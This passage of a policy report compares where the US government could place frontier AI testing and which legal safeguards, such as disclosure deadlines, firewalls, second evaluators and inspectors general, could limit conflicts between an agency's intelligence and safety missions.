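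The task force's report could still lead to stricter oversight. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards. The report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Trahan objected that Congress has not authorized the task force. Without that authorization, an agency that took over the task force's work would have only its existing powers.

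Clayton's own office could take on AI oversight. In May, the Office of the National Cyber Director wanted to put a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Clayton already coordinates the intelligence agencies, so his office would share much of the NSA's conflict between using flaws and repairing them. It would also be poorly suited to investigating companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision stating that the director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers.

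### A new agency with no other mission

A new agency would avoid the conflicts of all these host agencies because it would not also promote exports, run scientific projects that need AI models or intercept foreign communications. Its head could ask Congress for money directly and publish findings without a department's approval. Some lawmakers have proposed a Cabinet-level department for AI oversight, according to Mother Jones, but most of the detailed bills would assign oversight to an existing department.

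Delay is a strong objection to creating a separate agency, which would probably take longer and cost more to set up than a new office inside Commerce. Even the Commerce office might not be ready in time, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post. The FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary 180 days to write the main regulations, but someone must first choose that person, who must then set up an office and consult experts.

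The same post notes that the act creates the office in a single line of its definitions and authorizes no money for it. Congress could provide more, but its other bills suggest it may not be willing to spend much. The AI Security and Innovation Act allows CAISI to hire only 15 technical experts on special terms and caps their pay at the vice president's salary. The Great American draft removes the limit of 15 but keeps the pay cap. A new agency would also compete with CAISI, the NSA and the Department of Energy for the few experts willing to accept government pay.

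Congress could reduce these problems by moving CAISI's staff into the new agency as a group, much as it built the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators. CAISI could keep testing until the new agency opened. The office is small enough to move easily, but if a few experts left during the move, the agency could be unable to test for some dangers.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a slower route. The Energy Department would start the tests and later advise Congress on whether to create an agency, so Congress could learn from the early results. But the energy secretary would be recommending whether the department should lose a program it had just built, and might understate the case for moving it. An outside reviewer, such as Congress's auditors, would have less reason to understate that case.

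Congress will have to start again on most of these proposals in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work. A new agency could cause a similar dispute, since the committees with authority over Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security would all want to supervise it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they are short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto and would need dozens of Republican votes to move AI oversight against Trump's wishes.

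## Which legal safeguards reduce conflict between missions

Congress could also leave AI testing where it is and change the rules the host agency has to follow. Freeman and Rossi think that whether a job belongs to one agency or several may matter less than how well officials coordinate and share information. They point to the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed parts of more than 40 agencies. Disputes over who should investigate drug traffickers continued after the merger.

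### Ranking the goals in law

A statute can state which of an agency's goals comes first. This costs almost nothing, but the FAA's experience since 1996 suggests it may change little.

In 1960 Congress added wildlife to the purposes for which the US Forest Service managed its land, and in 1976 it required the Service to protect the diversity of animals and plants. Logging on that land still reached record levels in the 1980s. In 1991 Congress's auditors found that the Service had usually not monitored how its plans affected wildlife, although it had promised to. Members of Congress and the White House were partly to blame, because they kept pressing for more timber.

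These laws listed goals without ranking them, so they are an imperfect test. But a ranking would have had the same weakness, because checking whether the Service obeyed it would have required information the Service wasn't collecting.

An agency can evade a ranking of its goals by redefining the first one. If Congress told the Super Intelligence Force to put safety first, its leader could argue that staying ahead of America's rivals is the safest policy.

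A ranking of missions would be harder to evade if it governed one specific decision. For example, a law could use the thresholds for deaths and damage in Anthropic's draft bill. If tests showed that a model could exceed them, officials would have to warn whoever could reduce the danger before considering the model's value to intelligence or trade.

Congress can also keep a decision for itself. In 1964 it took away the Forest Service's power to create or abolish wilderness areas. It has since had to pass dozens of laws about individual areas, so this approach would suit only rare decisions about AI, such as whether an intelligence agency may keep using a model that its developer has withdrawn as too dangerous.

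### A separate budget, head and reporting line

An office with its own budget and leader can request money and publish unfavorable findings without its host agency's permission. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety researchers had neither their own budget nor their own leader. But a separate leader offers little protection if the president can dismiss that person for publishing an unwelcome finding.

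The Supreme Court has made it much harder to protect agency officials from dismissal. On June 29, 2026, it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The law had allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and a 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that limit. The Court overruled whatever remained of that decision, reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president (Supreme Court, 2026). The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.

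An agency that licensed AI models or ordered companies to withdraw them would need similar powers, so Congress probably could not protect its head from dismissal. The same day, the Court upheld that protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which no AI agency shares.

The Court didn't decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. It also wrote that its rule need not cover an agency with no executive power, and that some purely investigative and informative work may count as help for Congress. An office that tested AI models with their developers' consent and reported to Congress might qualify. It probably would not if it could also block a release or compel developers to cooperate. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving a testing office more power and giving its head more protection.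 An office that worked for Congress would also depend on the executive branch for access to most classified information.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other tools Congress still has. Congress can require Senate confirmation of an office's head, set procedures the office must follow, or put a commission in charge and require a quorum or a supermajority for it to act. In a commission balanced between the parties, a large enough supermajority would need at least one vote from the president's opponents.

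Under such voting rules, a president can stop the commission from acting at all by leaving seats empty. For AI oversight, Congress could require the large majority to *withhold* a serious finding, and let the staff report it if the commission can't meet. Congress could also require the office to send its budget request directly to Congress, so that members could see what the host agency had cut.

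These constitutional limits apply only in the United States. Parliament could protect the head of Britain's AISI from dismissal, and EU lawmakers could give the AI Office the kind of independence they already require of national authorities.

### Information firewalls

NASA's reporting system is the best-known success for this kind of safeguard. The FAA never receives most reporters' names, so the system goes further than a firewall inside one agency, which requires people to ignore what they or their colleagues already know.

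The host could also claim to have found the same information elsewhere. Suppose the NSA's testers learn of a software flaw from a developer's model, and a month later the agency's intelligence staff start using that flaw. The agency can say its own researchers discovered the flaw, and sometimes this will be true.

A useful clause would name the forbidden uses of information gathered through safety oversight, including espionage, contract negotiations, export enforcement and lawsuits against the developer. The host agency would have to keep test copies of models on separate machines and log everyone who opened them. If the agency later used the same information for another purpose, it would have to show from dated records that it already had that information. An outside inspector would need access to both the logs and the records.

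### Deadlines for disclosure

The Atomic Energy Commission hid its failed cooling tests from Congress despite a legal duty to report. The law set no deadline for reporting and no automatic consequence when officials ignored the duty.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes consequences for missed deadlines in AI testing. If the government's review period for a model expired, the developer could release it unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. If the reviewers failed to publish their required reports, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would end the program unless Congress renewed it.

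Congress could apply the same idea to dangerous findings by requiring the host to disclose a finding by a set deadline unless a named official signed an extension. Officials could still delay by calling a result preliminary, as the commission did with its 1965 accident study. The deadline should therefore run from the first written record of a result, not from the final report.

A report can put the method of attack in a classified annex and the warning in an unclassified summary. De Mooy notes that export rules already work this way, since the government has for decades published the technical limits that trigger controls while keeping its assessment methods secret. But Hickok (2026) writes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

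Officials may also write a summary too vague to be useful. A law could prevent this by requiring annual figures, such as how many models the agency tested, how many serious dangers it found, and how many it kept secret past the deadline. The government's figures on the equities process omit the last number.

### A second evaluator with equal access

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold for covered frontier models and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. The extra assessment would take time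 and money.

The proposal would probably catch technical errors, but it offers less protection against concealment. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers and is already their main customer, so a center would have a reason to avoid publicly contradicting the NSA.

Private evaluators have a similar problem with developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers largely decide who tests their models, what the testers see and what they may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, but disagreements over publication soon followed.

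State laws are moving toward independent evaluation at different speeds. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California has created an official status for independent evaluators but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

Equal access means both evaluators receive the same version of the model at the same time, with the same safeguards removed. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a finding about one version may not hold for the next. If the second evaluator gets an updated model and can't reproduce a danger the first one found, nobody will know whether the first was wrong or the developer fixed the problem.

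CAISI would be a better second evaluator for the NSA than a Pentagon-funded center, because CAISI answers to a different department. The law would have to give CAISI the staff and clearances it needs, and let it tell Congress about disagreements with the NSA without asking the NSA first.

### Consultation with a written reply

Congress often requires one agency to ask another's opinion before acting. An agency that builds or licenses things then has to hear from an agency with the opposite priority. In *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (2005), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman studied the effects of letting agencies lobby each other this way.

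Freeman and Rossi describe four versions of the duty to consult. A pesticide law says that the Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies, which probably changes little. The Endangered Species Act requires agencies to consult federal wildlife officials about major projects. In practice, those officials can almost veto a project, because an agency that ignores them risks penalties and a defeat in court. When the Environmental Protection Agency writes pesticide rules, it must ask the agriculture and health departments for comments. If they reply in writing within 30 days, it must publish the comments and its response.

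The fourth version applies to hydropower. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses dams that the federal government doesn't own, must ask other agencies for recommendations. FERC can reject a recommendation only if following it would conflict with the law, and it must publish its reasons. Handler's *Savior, Villain, or Victim?* adds that FERC must give a dam's environmental effects the same weight as its economic benefits.

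Congress strengthened these environmental duties in 1986, so researchers could compare decisions before and after. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner, 2001) analyzed 933 recommendations that wildlife agencies made about 72 dams relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The new law substantially changed FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. The law also affected how many recommendations the wildlife agencies made for each dam, which suggests that they changed their behavior too.

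This is the best statistical evidence for any of the eight safeguards, but it covers only decisions, not whether the rivers recovered. The 1986 law also changed FERC's goals as well as its procedures, so the study can't isolate the effect of the written replies.

Consultation can also end too early. JD Supra reports that Interior Department officials asked FERC to make a dam operator notify wildlife agencies about activities not considered in the license, and FERC refused. Frontier models change more often than dams, so an AI law should require a new consultation after each major update.

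Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult three officials before naming a covered frontier model, but not to answer them in writing. A stronger rule would give CAISI and CISA five working days to recommend what to do when the NSA wanted to keep a dangerous finding secret. The director would have to follow a joint recommendation or explain in writing why not.

Courts can review FERC's explanations, which gives FERC a reason to write good ones. They would rarely see a secret explanation from the NSA, so someone else, such as the congressional intelligence committees, would have to read it. The process would also have to be quick. FERC issues licenses for up to 50 years, according to GAO's *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010), so it has time for a long argument, but an AI developer may replace its model within months.

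### Watchdog offices inside the agency

Another option is to put an advocate for the neglected goal inside the agency. Schlanger (2014), in *Offices of Goodness*, uses that name for offices that promote a value important to Congress or the president but not central to the agency's work. Police forces, for example, have to prevent crime without violating civil rights. To protect those rights, Congress could try to make every officer care about them, give an outside agency more say over the police, or create an Office of Goodness within the force that offers advice but doesn't run operations.

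The advantage of placing AI oversight inside an agency is early access. An AI safety officer at the NSA could hear about a finding on the day the testers made it, long before an outside agency did, but would also have to stay on good terms with the people who controlled that access. Schlanger warns in a 2013 working paper that such offices don't become effective by themselves. Someone has to give them suitable tools, then maintain their influence and their commitment to the goal.

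A host agency can weaken the oversight office without abolishing it. The agency can leave the top job vacant, fill it with someone who rarely objects, or hold important meetings without the office, as officials did with CAISI in June 2026.

The safety officer would need a legal right to see every serious finding and attend any meeting about using it. The officer should also be able to attach a written dissent to any decision about using a finding, and to send that dissent to Congress. The dissent would not stop the agency, but its leaders could not later claim that nobody had warned them.

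### Inspectors general, auditors and whistleblowers

Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies, and they report to both Congress and the agency's head. The Congressional Research Service counted 70 such offices created by statute, according to Legis1. Congress strengthened their protection in 2022, and the president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" before removing an inspector general, according to Law & Crime.

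President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving the 30 days' notice the law requires. Eight sued, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again after 30 days, as CBS News reported. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Slaughter*, according to Government Executive (2025).

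The case shows that a notice requirement does little without a remedy. A stronger law could keep the inspector general in office until the notice period ends, or guarantee that an investigation would continue under a deputy. The courts might reject the first option after *Slaughter*, but the second would not limit whom the president can dismiss.

Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are safer from White House pressure because they work for Congress. Hickok notes that Trump's order gives them no role in the AI testing framework. An AI law could give them one by requiring a yearly audit of the testing records, including classified ones. But auditors tend to examine what Congress cares about, and at the offshore drilling agency that was revenue more than safety.

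Both kinds of watchdog depend on employees to report problems. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears claims from federal employees who say their superiors punished them for reporting wrongdoing. The National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* argues that *Slaughter* could let a president replace the board's members with loyalists, though the Court did not decide that question.

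NSA employees fall outside that system and rely mainly on inspectors general. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, they can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. But the act excludes differences of opinion about policy, and an agency could describe an objection to keeping a dangerous AI ability secret as one. An AI law could classify hiding a serious test result past its deadline as an urgent concern in every case.

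### When one safeguard weakens another

A firewall that encourages developers to share information can keep a warning from the people who need it. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI restricted what its intelligence staff could share with criminal investigators. According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), an FBI analyst misunderstood these rules and kept criminal investigators out of the search for a future hijacker a few weeks before the attacks.

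An exception for urgent warnings would address this problem, but a broad one would defeat the firewall. In the earlier example, a developer shared a worrying result only if it thought the chance of misuse was below 20%. Suppose a strict firewall lowers the developer's estimate to 10%. A narrow exception might raise it to 15%, and the developer would still share the result. An exception for anything that served "national security" might raise it to 25%. The developer would then keep the result to itself, and the government would have no warning to pass on.

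A narrow exception would let testers tell another agency only what it needs to protect people, and would bar that agency from using the information against the developer. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees should be inside the firewall, because otherwise an employee who reported misconduct to them could break the rule that protects the developer.

If the law forces an agency to publish a flaw after 90 days and the repair takes a year, attackers have nine months to exploit it. The law should therefore require the agency to disclose by the deadline only that a danger exists, and set a later date for disclosing how the flaw can be exploited.

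A second evaluator makes concealment harder but gives thieves another copy of the model to steal. For the most dangerous models, the second team could work on the first team's computers, as long as the first team couldn't read its questions or delete its results.

### A hypothetical: the NSA wants what its testers found

Suppose a developer voluntarily gives the NSA an unreleased model 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. With the model's safeguards off, the testers find that it can break into remote-access software used by both American hospitals and foreign ministries. Whenever the software's maker fixes one flaw, the model can find another. The developer hasn't noticed this ability, and the NSA's intelligence staff want to use it for six months before anyone else finds out.

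Under today's public rules, the testers' report goes to the NSA's director, who is also responsible for the intelligence staff. The director may designate the model a covered frontier model even if everyone consulted objects. The equities process could bring in other agencies, but it covers individual flaws, whereas the intelligence staff mainly want the model's ability to find new ones.

No published rule requires the director to tell the developer, CAISI or the hospitals by a certain date, though the unpublished framework may contain one. The NSA could stay silent while the developer released the model, but then criminals might find the same ability. If the agency asked for a delay instead, the developer would know something was wrong but perhaps not what to fix.

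A law with all eight safeguards might set the timetable below. The dates are illustrative and run from the first written record of the result.

| Deadline | Who must be told | What they can do | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The NSA's safety officer and inspector general | Check that nobody uses the test copy for espionage | Nobody; the ban is in the law |
| Day 3 | CAISI, with access to the same version | Repeat the test | Nobody |
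| Day 5 | The developer | Repair the model or delay its release | The director, for five days, with written reasons |
| Day 10 | CISA | Recommend, with CAISI, whether to warn the software's maker and the hospitals | The director, in writing, by day 17; after that, only the president |
| Day 21 | The intelligence committees, in a classified report | Question officials, refuse money or propose a law | Nobody |
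| Day 90 | The public, in an unclassified summary | Replace or disconnect the software | The president, for 30 days at a time |

Ranking the goals affects the recommendation on day 10. Because the danger to hospitals passes the law's threshold, CISA and CAISI have to consider a warning before they consider the model's value for intelligence work. If they recommend a warning, the director must either issue it by day 17 or send a written objection to the president. The safety officer can attach a dissent to that objection.

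The president has the final say within the executive branch, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably can't give that power to an independent official. But Congress can require the president to decide in writing, as it already does for covert action. If each order to withhold the warning lasts only 30 days, keeping it secret for six months would take about six signed orders, each reported to the intelligence committees. The president might still be right to sign one, for example to give the software's maker time to prepare a repair, provided the maker has been told about the flaw.

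Congress could pass a law ending the secrecy, but the president could veto it. The committees could also refuse to fund the operation, but their members could not warn the hospitals without revealing classified information. If the president and the committees kept approving the operation, the hospitals would remain exposed even though everyone had followed the law.

The director could also discourage the testers from writing anything down, so that the timetable would not start. The inspector general would then have to compare the model's access logs with the recorded findings. If testers had spent two weeks attacking hospital software and recorded no result, the inspector general could ask them under oath what they had found.
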